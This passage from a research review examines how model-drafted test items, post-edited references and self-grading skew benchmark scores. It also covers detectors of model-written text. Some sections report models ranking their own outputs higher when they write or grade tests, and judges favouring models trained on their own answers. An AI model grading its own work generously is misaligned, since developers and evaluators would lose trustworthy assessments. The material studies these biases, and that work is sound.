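In the Czech case, Online-B had an advantage because it had drafted the reference. A developer who trains on generated data faces a less direct form of this problem, because the model under test learned from text with the same origin as the test. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) openly reports an example from Amazon's translation service.

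Amazon had a large collection of translations drafted by older machine translation systems and corrected by people. It wanted to use the corrections to improve a newer language model, GPT-OSS 120B. For English–Hindi, the researchers trained the model on about 24,000 corrected segments and tested it on 5,000 later ones, using the corrected translations as references.

The simplest method was fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the corrected translations. The researchers' own method, StalePO, aims to learn from the corrections without picking up the older system's wording. It uses each correction as a hint about what was wrong with the draft. Training makes both versions less likely, with a larger reduction for the draft, while keeping the model close to its own original translations.

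The researchers measured quality without a reference by having another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check every translation for seven things, including accuracy, fluency and adherence to Amazon's style guide. The last column of the table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of segments that passed all seven checks.

| Training method | BLEU against post-edits | Change in segments passing all checks |
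|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.41 | n/a |
| Fine-tuning on the post-edits | 45.82 | +1.8 |
| DPO, a standard way to train on preferences | 39.07 | −0.4 |
| BAPO-Down, a simpler version of StalePO | 41.04 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | 36.37 | +14.9 |

Fine-tuning raised BLEU by 8.4 points but barely changed the pass rate. StalePO raised the pass rate the most but had the lowest BLEU score of the eight models tested, below even the untrained one. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have chosen fine-tuning and discarded StalePO. BAPO-Down, however, improved on both measures.

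StalePO also scored lowest on COMET, though by less than a point. COMET is a newer metric that uses a neural network to compare translations, so BLEU's crudeness doesn't fully explain the result.

Dhaipule and colleagues explain the reversal by showing that the corrections stayed close to the drafts. They counted the edits needed to turn each system's translation into the corrected version, relative to its length. The average was 0.426 for the old system and 0.517 for the new model. The corrected version was closer to the old system's output in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new model's in 23.7%, with the rest tied. The Czech case used much the same comparison but also had an independent human translation. Without one here, some of the difference could come from the new model's style being unlike any translator's.

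The fine-tuned model learned the old system's vocabulary along with the editors' corrections, and both raised its BLEU score because the references had the same origin. Training on GPT-4o's output and testing against reference answers that experts had drafted with GPT-4o could produce the same false gain. The two cases differ in that the Amazon training data and references also share the habits of human editors. Without independent references, we can't tell how much of the 8.4 points came from the old system and how much from the people who corrected it.

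The evidence that StalePO is better also has limits. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points in the share passing all checks, close to Claude's figure. But they compared StalePO only with the original model, so the only evidence for the small gain from fine-tuning is Claude's judgment. StalePO also made accuracy worse, by 5.4 points according to Claude and 3.5 according to the translators.

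Much of the improvement was in style, since Amazon's guide calls for everyday words borrowed from English over formal Hindi ones. Someone who cared more about accuracy than house style might reasonably prefer a different model. That still wouldn't justify trusting BLEU here, because fine-tuning scored higher on it for resembling the references, not for being more accurate.

### Paraphrased and alternative references

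Even references that people write unaided can bias scores towards one kind of system. Human translators often follow the word order and phrasing of the source, which gives translations a recognisable style called translationese. Machine translation systems do this too, so BLEU tends to give them higher scores for it.

Google researchers noticed the problem when they built a model that rewrites machine translations to sound more natural. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (Freitag, Caswell and Roy, 2019) reports that human raters found the rewritten translations better in every case, but their BLEU scores fell.

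A year later, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, changed the references instead. They asked linguists to paraphrase WMT's German reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning, and scored three English–German systems against both versions. One system was trained only on human translations. Another added the rewriting model, and the third added back-translation, training on German text paired with machine translations of it into English.

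| Measure | Human translations only | With rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, out of 100 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the original reference put the worst system first, while scoring against the paraphrased one put all three in the right order. The differences of 0.2 points in the bottom row are too small to prove much, but the paraphrases also raised the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79 for the 22 systems entered in the 2019 competition, and from 0.75 to 0.91 in a repeat with the 2018 competition.

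The matching word sequences help explain this. With the original reference, the best system's most frequent four-token match was the German for ", he said.", with 28 occurrences. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry some of the content. A system can no longer score well just by using the same stock phrases as the translator.

Paraphrasing probably also removes traces of post-editing. Kloudová and colleagues point out that a paraphraser is likely to change the kind of wording that a post-editor keeps from a machine draft. If the original references contained undisclosed post-editing, which nobody has shown, this could explain some of the benefit that the Google researchers saw.

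Freitag, Grangier and Caswell also commissioned a second ordinary reference from a service that banned machine translation and used software to block pasting. Used alone, the new reference gave a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. Combining it with the original gave 0.75, apparently because both had the same translationese. The paraphrases worked better than either, even though raters judged them slightly less accurate than the translations they came from.

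A changed system ranking is not enough to show that a reference translation was post-edited, because two good references can also produce different rankings. In 2021, Freitag, Rei and colleagues checked how often BLEU agreed with professional translators about which of two English–German systems was better. It agreed 90% of the time when it used reference C and 69% of the time when it used reference D, although the translators had judged C and D almost equally good. The researchers could not explain the difference. The conclusion in the Czech case is secure because of the inherited errors and the agency's admission.

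An inaccurate reference can do even more damage. For a set of Chinese–English talks, the original reference was worse than the output of every machine system, averaging more than one major error per segment. With that reference, automatic metrics picked the better of two systems only 42% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance. A new, much more accurate reference raised the average to 64%.

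Good references have become harder to get as machine translation has improved. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) compared WMT's human references with the competing systems in the years when professionals marked the errors in both. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none came first in any of the three pairs, and one of the two English–German references ranked ninth of 19. A buyer who wants the most accurate reference now has a good reason to let translators start from a machine's draft, but the resulting test will favour the system that wrote the draft.

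Newer metrics don't remove this conflict. Kim, Park and Kim found that deliberately damaged references generally affect recent metrics based on neural networks less than older ones. But a good post-edited reference isn't damaged in that sense. The agency's Czech text was the best translation in the competition, so a metric trained only to discount bad references would probably not have discounted it.

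## Experiments on test sets written by or with language models

The translation cases were discovered because someone became suspicious, and nobody had controlled how much of each draft the translators kept. In an experiment, researchers decide who or what writes the test and can then compare scores. Most of these experiments use tests that a model wrote alone. The contaminated share of such a test is 100% and no expert has corrected it, so the advantage it gives the model that wrote it is probably close to the largest that assisted authoring could cause.

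### Tests that a model writes alone

A model can favour itself by writing a test that suits it or by grading its own answers generously. Xu and colleagues measured both effects in translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best systems at the 2025 round of WMT. They tried three arrangements:

- **Writing only.** Each model wrote 200 passages per language pair and all three translated them. MetricX-QE, an automatic metric unrelated to the three models, scored the translations.
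- **Grading only.** Each model graded translations of 200 human-written passages from FLORES-200, the successor to FLORES-101.
- **Both.** Each model wrote the passages and graded the translations.

The researchers ranked the three translations of each passage, with 1 as the best rank, and calculated

self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

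A negative number means that the model ranks higher on its own test than on its rivals' tests, so a value of −0.5 means it ranks half a place higher. The table gives averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grading only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
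| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first. On Claude's test, Claude had an average rank of 1.12 and Gemini 1.46, while on Gemini's test, Gemini had 1.22 and Claude 1.56. A developer choosing among the three would have picked a different model depending on which one ran the test.

These figures don't show that the two biases add up, although Xu and colleagues conclude that they compound. Letting a model grade as well as write increased the bias in all three cases. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, the bias was smaller when the model did both than when it only graded. The grading-only test used different passages, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

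The writing-only row applies to an expert-written test with an unrelated grader, and it has the smallest bias for every model. Models can still favor their own answers when they grade against human-written criteria. Pombal and colleagues had models grade answers using HealthBench's physician-written criteria. Gemma-4B, a small Google model, overestimated its own answers by nearly 11 points relative to its usual standard, although Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. An experiment on the effect of who wrote a test therefore needs a grader unrelated to the systems being compared.

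Some of the writing bias comes from repetitive text that an expert reviewer would never accept. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's passages contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One Gemini passage repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times. Gemini did better on its own broken text than the other models did.

The researchers also compared the 50 passages from each model that were least like its other passages with the 50 that were most alike. Using the more varied passages reduced the writing bias from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to nearly zero for Claude.

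The bias was also much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, it ranged from −0.15 to +0.14 even when the models did both jobs. On open-ended English questions for chatbots, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.21 for GPT-4.1. This probably overstates GPT-4.1's preference for itself, because GPT-4.1's test gave all three models better average ranks than the other tests did, perhaps because ties were more common.

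### What a wrong answer key adds

Xu and colleagues' writing-only test had no answer key. Yuan and colleagues studied tests with questions and answers, and compared them with human-written benchmarks. They divided a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then defined self-bias as

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on the human-written benchmark

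A model has a self-bias of 0.10 if, for example, it scores 5% above the group average on the human-written benchmark and 15% above it on the benchmark it wrote itself. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models had probably seen the human-written benchmarks in training, which would inflate their scores on those benchmarks and make their self-bias look too small.

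When a model supplied the answer key to human-written questions, its relative score rose by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding, compared with 0.021 and 0.006 when it paraphrased the questions. The estimate for the choice of topics is less reliable, because OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for the human annotators.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias by having several models build the benchmark together, in four steps:

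1. The models pool their lists of topics and other attributes before writing questions.
2. A randomly chosen model paraphrases each question.
3. Each model reconsiders its answer key after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning.
4. The researchers merge the benchmarks, taking more items from those whose results agree with the merged benchmark, and repeat the weighting until it settles.

This procedure reduced self-bias from an average of 0.113 to 0.009 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The correlation with results on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the models' questions. In mathematics, using the better of the two generation methods, self-bias started at 0.121 and was still 0.100 after the first three steps. Mixing the benchmarks in equal parts lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting then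 lowered it to 0.014.

Mixing questions from several models limits the advantage each model gets from its own questions, partly because a model that wrote a fifth of the questions can have that advantage on only a fifth of the test. Mixing can't remove mistakes or omissions that all the models share.

With equal mixing, increasing the number of questions per subtask from 50 to 200 didn't by itself reduce self-bias, which stayed at about 0.021.

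### People who see a model's suggestions

The effect of assisted authoring depends on how often experts reject a chatbot's suggestions. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers mostly accepted them. A majority of the five crowdworkers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did, depending on how the researchers displayed them. One version introduced the list as "Suggested tags from AI", so telling people where the suggestions came from did little to make them resist.

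The researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Llama's F1 score was 0.44 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's score had risen almost identically when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions.

GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.62 between their labels) more than either agreed with unaided workers. Labels made with Llama's help would therefore probably raise GPT-4's score too, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

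The effect varied widely between themes. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 with or without assisted labels. For "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", its score rose from 0.28 with unassisted labels to 0.82 with assisted ones. Suggestions could change the most labels where the workers and the model understood a theme differently, and a test of human judgment is supposed to detect those disagreements. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers, so a benchmark team couldn't find the affected labels by asking its writers how sure they were.

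An earlier experiment was more reassuring. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that suggestions made labelling faster and introduced negligible bias. However, those suggestions came from pre-chatbot models whose performance the paper calls mediocre. Annotators accepted fewer suggestions from the less accurate models, so they seem to have adjusted their trust to the quality of the advice. If experts do the same with current chatbots, they will accept most of the chatbots' suggestions.

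### Doctors who edit a model's drafts

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had experts write whole answers, a task much closer to writing reference answers than labelling is. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and another gave GPT-4o instructions for revising its draft. Other doctors from the group then rated the 432 answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

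| Measure | From scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time, in seconds | 52 | 28 | 46 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafts the doctor changed | n/a | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |

The raters judged the assisted answers significantly more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. But the doctors who could directly edit GPT-4o's drafts submitted 110 of the 144 (76%) unchanged. A benchmark that used these 144 answers as its references would mostly be comparing other models with GPT-4o, while attributing the answers to practising surgeons.

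The doctors didn't necessarily agree with everything they left in the drafts. One would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before a head bath, but kept GPT-4o's advice of one week because it wasn't completely wrong. Another said the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

In the drafts they edited directly, doctors made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and only 14 additions. This fits the idea that reviewers notice what is wrong or unnecessary more easily than what is missing. The doctors caught some real errors. For example, one corrected GPT-4o's statement to patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, writing that some steps do use needles.

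Editing the drafts also saved the doctors no time. Edited answers took 50 seconds on average, about as long as answers written from scratch, so the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged.

The comparison probably makes the drafts look better than they are. The answers doctors wrote from scratch averaged about a sentence, and some barely answered the patient, such as one that said to follow the doctor's instructions carefully. The doctors weren't paid for the study, and they were writing to patients rather than writing a test. Experts with 10 hours to spend on a benchmark task would write fuller answers and might edit drafts more thoroughly.

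Doctors also rely on drafts less in some real hospital systems. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of model-drafted replies and reports that adoption was low in live pilots and clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians in one hospital started from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft used about 86% of its words.

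How much experts edit a model's draft may depend on whether the model has the information it needs. A reply to a real patient often depends on that person's history, which a draft can easily get wrong. Answers to common questions about cataract surgery mostly don't depend on a patient's history, and neither do answers to test questions that include all the necessary facts. So heavy editing in hospitals is not good evidence that experts would heavily edit drafts of test items.

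### Whether assisted writers become more alike

Benchmark teams hire many experts partly to get a range of views. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested whether sharing a model narrows that range. They hired 38 experienced freelance writers through Upwork and collected 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned using people's ratings of its output.

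Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70%, and the models wrote about a third of the text. The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists overlapped between writers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant.

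That increase is only about 8%, so these writers' essays were still far from identical. The extra similarity came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT had supplied, while the writers' own sentences remained as varied as before. The difference between the two models matters because current chatbots, like InstructGPT, have had this kind of tuning. In a typical assisted essay, about 40% of the key points came from sentences written mostly by the model.

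*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a later experiment with students, reports instead that access to AI did not make their essays more alike. The essays' similarity to the assigned reading changed by less than 0.001, from a baseline of 0.814. The reading may have kept the essays so similar that a chatbot could do little to make them more alike.

However, shared source material can't fully explain the different results, since the flagged summaries on Prolific were more alike than the others even though everyone worked from the same abstracts. How much model text people keep may matter more than whether they have access to a model.

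Assistance doesn't always make a test easier for models. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues gave crowdworkers suggested questions to approve, change or reject. In some versions of the task, the workers tried to find questions that another model would answer wrongly. The suggestions made them over 30% faster and more than quintupled the rate at which that model answered wrongly. These questions were for training data, but many expert benchmarks also select for questions that models fail. A language model may therefore have helped draft a test that is very hard for all current models.

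### Answering without reading the whole question

Researchers knew before chatbots existed that the way people write a test can give away its answers. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, in which a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

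Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It got 67% right, when it should have done no better than guessing, which gives about 34%. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied data set, it scored 52–54%.

The crowdworkers had relied on shortcuts. They often wrote false sentences by using words such as "nobody" or by saying someone was asleep when the premise described an activity. They wrote sentences that were merely possible by adding a reason or purpose, and true ones by making the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dogs" to "animals".

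Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "there are animals outdoors" as the example of a true hypothesis. A single example shown to every writer can influence a whole data set, and a chatbot that every writer consults could do the same on a larger scale.

These clues inflated the scores of systems that did see the premise. The best of three systems scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, but only 72.7% on the questions that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Removing the easy questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can create new clues. If a researcher deletes every false hypothesis containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a hypothesis is not false.

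Test sets written by experts can also contain clues to the answers. MedNLI is a similar data set in which physicians wrote hypotheses about clinical notes. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 62.6 on its test set, compared with 33.3 for guessing. A test that experts wrote unaided is independent of the generator, but it can have its own artifacts. Training on a generator's output may well teach a system the generator's artifacts, but there is no particular reason it would teach the experts' artifacts.

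Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, came close to testing this directly. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the crowdworkers' instructions and had each model write its own version of part of SNLI. They trained a hypothesis-only classifier on each version and tested every classifier on every version. The last column of the table gives each classifier's uplift on GPT-4's questions.

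| Classifier trained on text by | Accuracy on human-written questions | Accuracy on GPT-4's questions | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 72% | 88% | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 96% | 31 |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 81% | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 72% | 21 |

Every classifier scored higher on GPT-4's questions than on human-written ones, including the one trained only on human-written examples. The classifier trained on GPT-4's text gained the most. GPT-4's writing was repetitive, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of its false hypotheses.

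The classifier trained on crowdworkers' text leads by 7 points on human-written questions and trails by 8 on GPT-4's. By the formula for when a ranking flips, it falls behind once the contaminated share, *e*, exceeds 7/15, or about 47%. At a share of one-third, its lead would have shrunk from 7 points to 2.

Checking the answers would not have prevented this. Proebsting and Poliak reviewed a sample of 300 questions from each set and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers'.

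The 47% threshold is not an estimate for expert benchmarks. The classifiers saw only the hypothesis, so they could learn only from clues in it. A follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), points out that systems able to do well without the premise still use it in practice, so it's unclear how much harm the clues do. GPT-4 also wrote both the training and test questions from the same prompt, and no human edited them. A draft edited by an expert would have much less in common with a general collection of GPT-4's output.

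### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to have had experts write one version of a test with a model and another without, and then scored systems trained on that model's output. Each existing study lacks part of this design. Sharma and colleagues had experts and drafts but didn't use the answers to score any models. Proebsting and Poliak trained on a generator's text, but no person helped write the test. In Amazon's post-editing study, both the training data and the references began as machine drafts, but there were no independent references for comparison.

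*Preference Leakage* provides the best evidence that a model trained on another model's answers picks up habits that the other model rewards as a judge. The researchers trained two small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's win rate for the model trained on its own answers exceeded the two judges' average win rate for that model. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the excess averaged 24% for one small model and 28% for the other. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends heavily on which models are involved.

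The bias grew with the share of generated text in the training data. It was strongest in the smallest models, which may learn format and style more readily than content.

In that experiment, the generator graded the answers but did not write the test. A judge can favor familiar style in any answer it reads, while a reference answer or rubric contains only those of the generator's preferences that the expert left in. A model-drafted test therefore probably has a smaller effect than the one in that experiment, especially if an unrelated system does the grading.

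Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) reports that students scored significantly lower on questions written with a model's help than on questions their instructor wrote. The assisted questions were closer to the textbook, and the students may have been used to the instructor's phrasing. But GPT-4's inference questions were easier for every classifier. The full experiment would therefore also need a system with no link to the generator, for comparison.

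Without the full experiment, the direction of the bias is easier to predict than its size. If experts keep much of a model's draft in their reference answers or rubrics, the scores of systems trained on that model's output will probably rise more than those of unrelated systems. The small effect of paraphrasing suggests that the gain could be close to zero where experts use a model only to polish English questions. No existing result gives a reliable estimate of the gain when experts draft answers with a model and then edit them.

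Cost may be one reason for the gap. Suppose two systems get different results on 30% of right-or-wrong questions. Researchers would need about 200 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the systems' uplifts, like the one between the classifiers trained on GPT-4's text and on crowdworkers' text. They would need about 1,900 of each to detect a 5-point difference. Having experts write both versions for the same cases, or using rubrics with many criteria, would reduce those numbers. But a small experiment that found no difference could easily have missed a bias large enough to reverse a close comparison.

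## Detecting model-assisted text in a test set

A developer who suspects that experts used a chatbot to write test items may want to estimate the share of items affected, or may need to decide whether to remove a particular item or writer. A detector can be accurate enough for the estimate but too inaccurate for the decision.

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a developer runs it on 1,000 items.

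| | Contaminated share 10% | Contaminated share 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted items | 100 | 20 |
| Assisted items flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Human-written items | 900 | 980 |
| Human-written items flagged by mistake | 9 | 9.8 |
| False accusations among all flags | 9 of 99 (9%) | 9.8 of 27.8 (35%) |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the proportion of its flags that are wrong rises from one in eleven to more than one in three. This is because the column with the lower share of assisted items has far fewer of them to find and slightly more human-written items to flag by mistake.

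The estimate of the share isn't affected in the same way. In the right-hand column, the detector flags 2.78% of the items, and the prevalence formula converts this to 2%. With 1,000 items, the estimate could vary by chance from about 1% to 3%, which is still useful to a developer who feared that the share was 30%.

Several flags on one writer's items may all come from the same mistake. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a detector will consistently misclassify a person whose natural style resembles a model's. Judging a writer by several items is therefore less safe than it would be if the detector's errors were independent. With independent errors, an expert who wrote 25 items unaided would have a 22% chance of at least one false flag but only a 0.2% chance of three or more.

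Detectors rarely flag some kinds of professional text. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 32,516 reports that financial analysts issued in 2023 and 2024. Pangram flagged 105 of them, or 0.3%, as containing model-written content. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would account for all 105 flags, while a rate of one in 10,000 would account for only about three.

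### General-purpose detectors

Most detectors use only the finished text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares the main designs. Some detectors count features such as sentence length, repetition and hedging words. Others are small language models fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and model writing. Perplexity detectors measure how well a language model can predict each word, because model-written text is usually more predictable than human text. A developer can also ask a chatbot whether a person or a model wrote a text.

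Chatbots used to be bad at judging whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to 72 models released since July 2024. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

They also tested some of the models on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully model-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none, though Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be about 0.03%. Even at that rate, if 2% of a test set's items were fully model-written and people wrote the rest, fewer than 2% of the items Pangram flagged would be false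 positives.

Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram. However, the paper's finding that general chatbots match Pangram's product, in one case at less than a tenth of the price, does not promote that product.

Many of the test documents were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. On 200 stories too recent to have been included, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower. Errors may be more common in recent news. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram classified as human-written, and nobody knows which detector was right.

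Other researchers have also measured low error rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors rarely labeled essays submitted before ChatGPT existed as "AI". *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists similar claims by the vendors, including 99.98% accuracy for an earlier version of Pangram and a false-positive rate of 0.08% for GPTZero.

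Good detectors can give different estimates of how much of a test set is contaminated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as model-written and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero's labels differed for 108 of the first group and only 10 of the second. The estimated model-written share of these 1,000 articles would be 50% using Pangram and 40% using GPTZero.

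Test items are also harder to classify than most of these documents, partly because they are technical. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) reports how accurately language models recognise unedited human writing. A small Claude model scored 91–96% on essays, reports and news but only 53% on academic abstracts. A better detector in the same test scored 86% on abstracts and at least 99% on the other kinds of text. Rilla and colleagues warn that some detectors often misjudge human text with a formulaic structure, and lists of grading criteria are highly formulaic.

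Length is another problem, because a criterion may be a single sentence, while the documents that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words. A developer could join all of a writer's criteria into one document to give the detector more text. But the result would not show which criteria were assisted, and the detector might miss a few assisted ones among many.

Perplexity detectors are more likely to falsely flag experts who write in a second language. These writers may use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases, which makes their text easier to predict. Desai and colleagues measured very low false-positive rates, but only on English texts. They excluded other languages because they suspected that some of the supposedly human texts were machine translations.

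*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 8% for the commercial detector Originality.AI on Arabic text. If the detector in the example above had that rate and 2% of the texts were contaminated, about four in five accusations would be false. A developer therefore needs a false-positive rate measured on the same kind of text and writer, for example on documents that the same experts wrote before ChatGPT.

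### Classifiers trained for one task

A developer can instead train a classifier on the exact kind of text in the test set, as Veselovsky and colleagues did for medical summaries in 2023. Training requires human examples from comparable writers and model-written examples, which are easy to produce by giving several chatbots the same instructions the experts received.

Such classifiers are nearly perfect on texts from the same collection as their training texts. Baidya and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Fine-tuned classifiers scored at least 0.994 on such texts, but all of them did worse on a different collection. Perrone and Romano (2026), summarizing this work in *ARB*, reported that every family of detectors lost 5 to 30 points on a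 100-point scale when the subject or the generator changed.

A classifier can also learn to rely on length, because chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones. Such a classifier might score well on answers of different lengths, then fail on a test set whose writers all had the same word limit. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a model-written answer within 20% of its length.

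The main difficulty in training a classifier for expert test sets is finding examples known to be human-written. Many medical abstracts date from before 2022, but few rubrics from that period are in the format that current benchmarks use. A developer could take newer rubrics from writers who say they worked unaided, but if some of them used a chatbot, the classifier would learn to treat chatbot writing as human and would flag too little text. The developer would not see this problem in the measured accuracy, because the validation data would contain the same false labels.

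### Experienced readers

Some people are very good at recognising model-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles. Five regularly used language models for writing or editing, and the other four rarely used models or used them only for other tasks.

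On the first 60 articles, the four inexperienced readers did little better than chance, catching 57% of the model-written articles and wrongly flagging 52% of the human ones. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4 on a five-point scale. They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign that a model wrote the article. That rule would work very badly on a physician's grading criteria, which are likely to have both.

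The five experienced readers then judged 300 articles, half of them model-written. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, a model-written article that they took for human writing. The researchers didn't train them or tell them which answers were right. The readers looked for formulaic structures, vaguely optimistic endings and words that models overuse. Pangram was the only automatic detector that matched them.

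Individual readers were much less reliable than the vote. One of the five identified all 30 articles by Claude but only 5 of 30 by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round. Someone who can recognize one model's writing may miss another's, so a benchmark team should use more than one reader and test them on current models.

The vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, though its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Russell and colleagues paid each of the five readers $865 to read 300 articles, or about $14 per article in total. At that price, reading 1,000 items would cost over $14,000, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which Desai and colleagues found about as accurate as Pangram, costs $27 per 1,000 documents.

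Russell and colleagues chose articles that need no specialist knowledge. For a set of legal or medical criteria, the best reader might be a professional who also writes with chatbots regularly, because they could tell the profession's stock phrases from the model's.

### Traces of how the text was written

Researchers who collect text from crowdworkers look at more than its wording to detect model use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed model use. The table lists the signals they named, with an assessment of how each would apply to expert test writing.

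| Signal | Researchers | Likely value with paid experts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 | Depends on the reader's experience |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 | Weak if experts edit drafts or are paid by the hour |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 | Fluency is normal, but a lack of specifics is suspicious |
| Similar answers from several workers | 14 | Good where several experts write about the same case |
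| Markup formatting | 14 | Strong if the instructions didn't call for it |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 13 | Good if the developer can guess the model and prompt |
| Workers said they used a tool | 9 | Strong, but people under a ban have a reason to stay silent |

Investigators exposed the Czech references by comparing them with the suspected system's translations. Comparing an item with chatbot output is harder, because a chatbot gives a different answer each time and its answers depend on a prompt that the developer hasn't seen.

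Records of the writing process provide evidence that doesn't depend on style. A log can show whether the writer pasted text, how long they worked and how the text changed. False starts and rewording suggest a person composed the text, while a finished paragraph that appears all at once suggests it came from somewhere else. That source could still be the expert's own notes.

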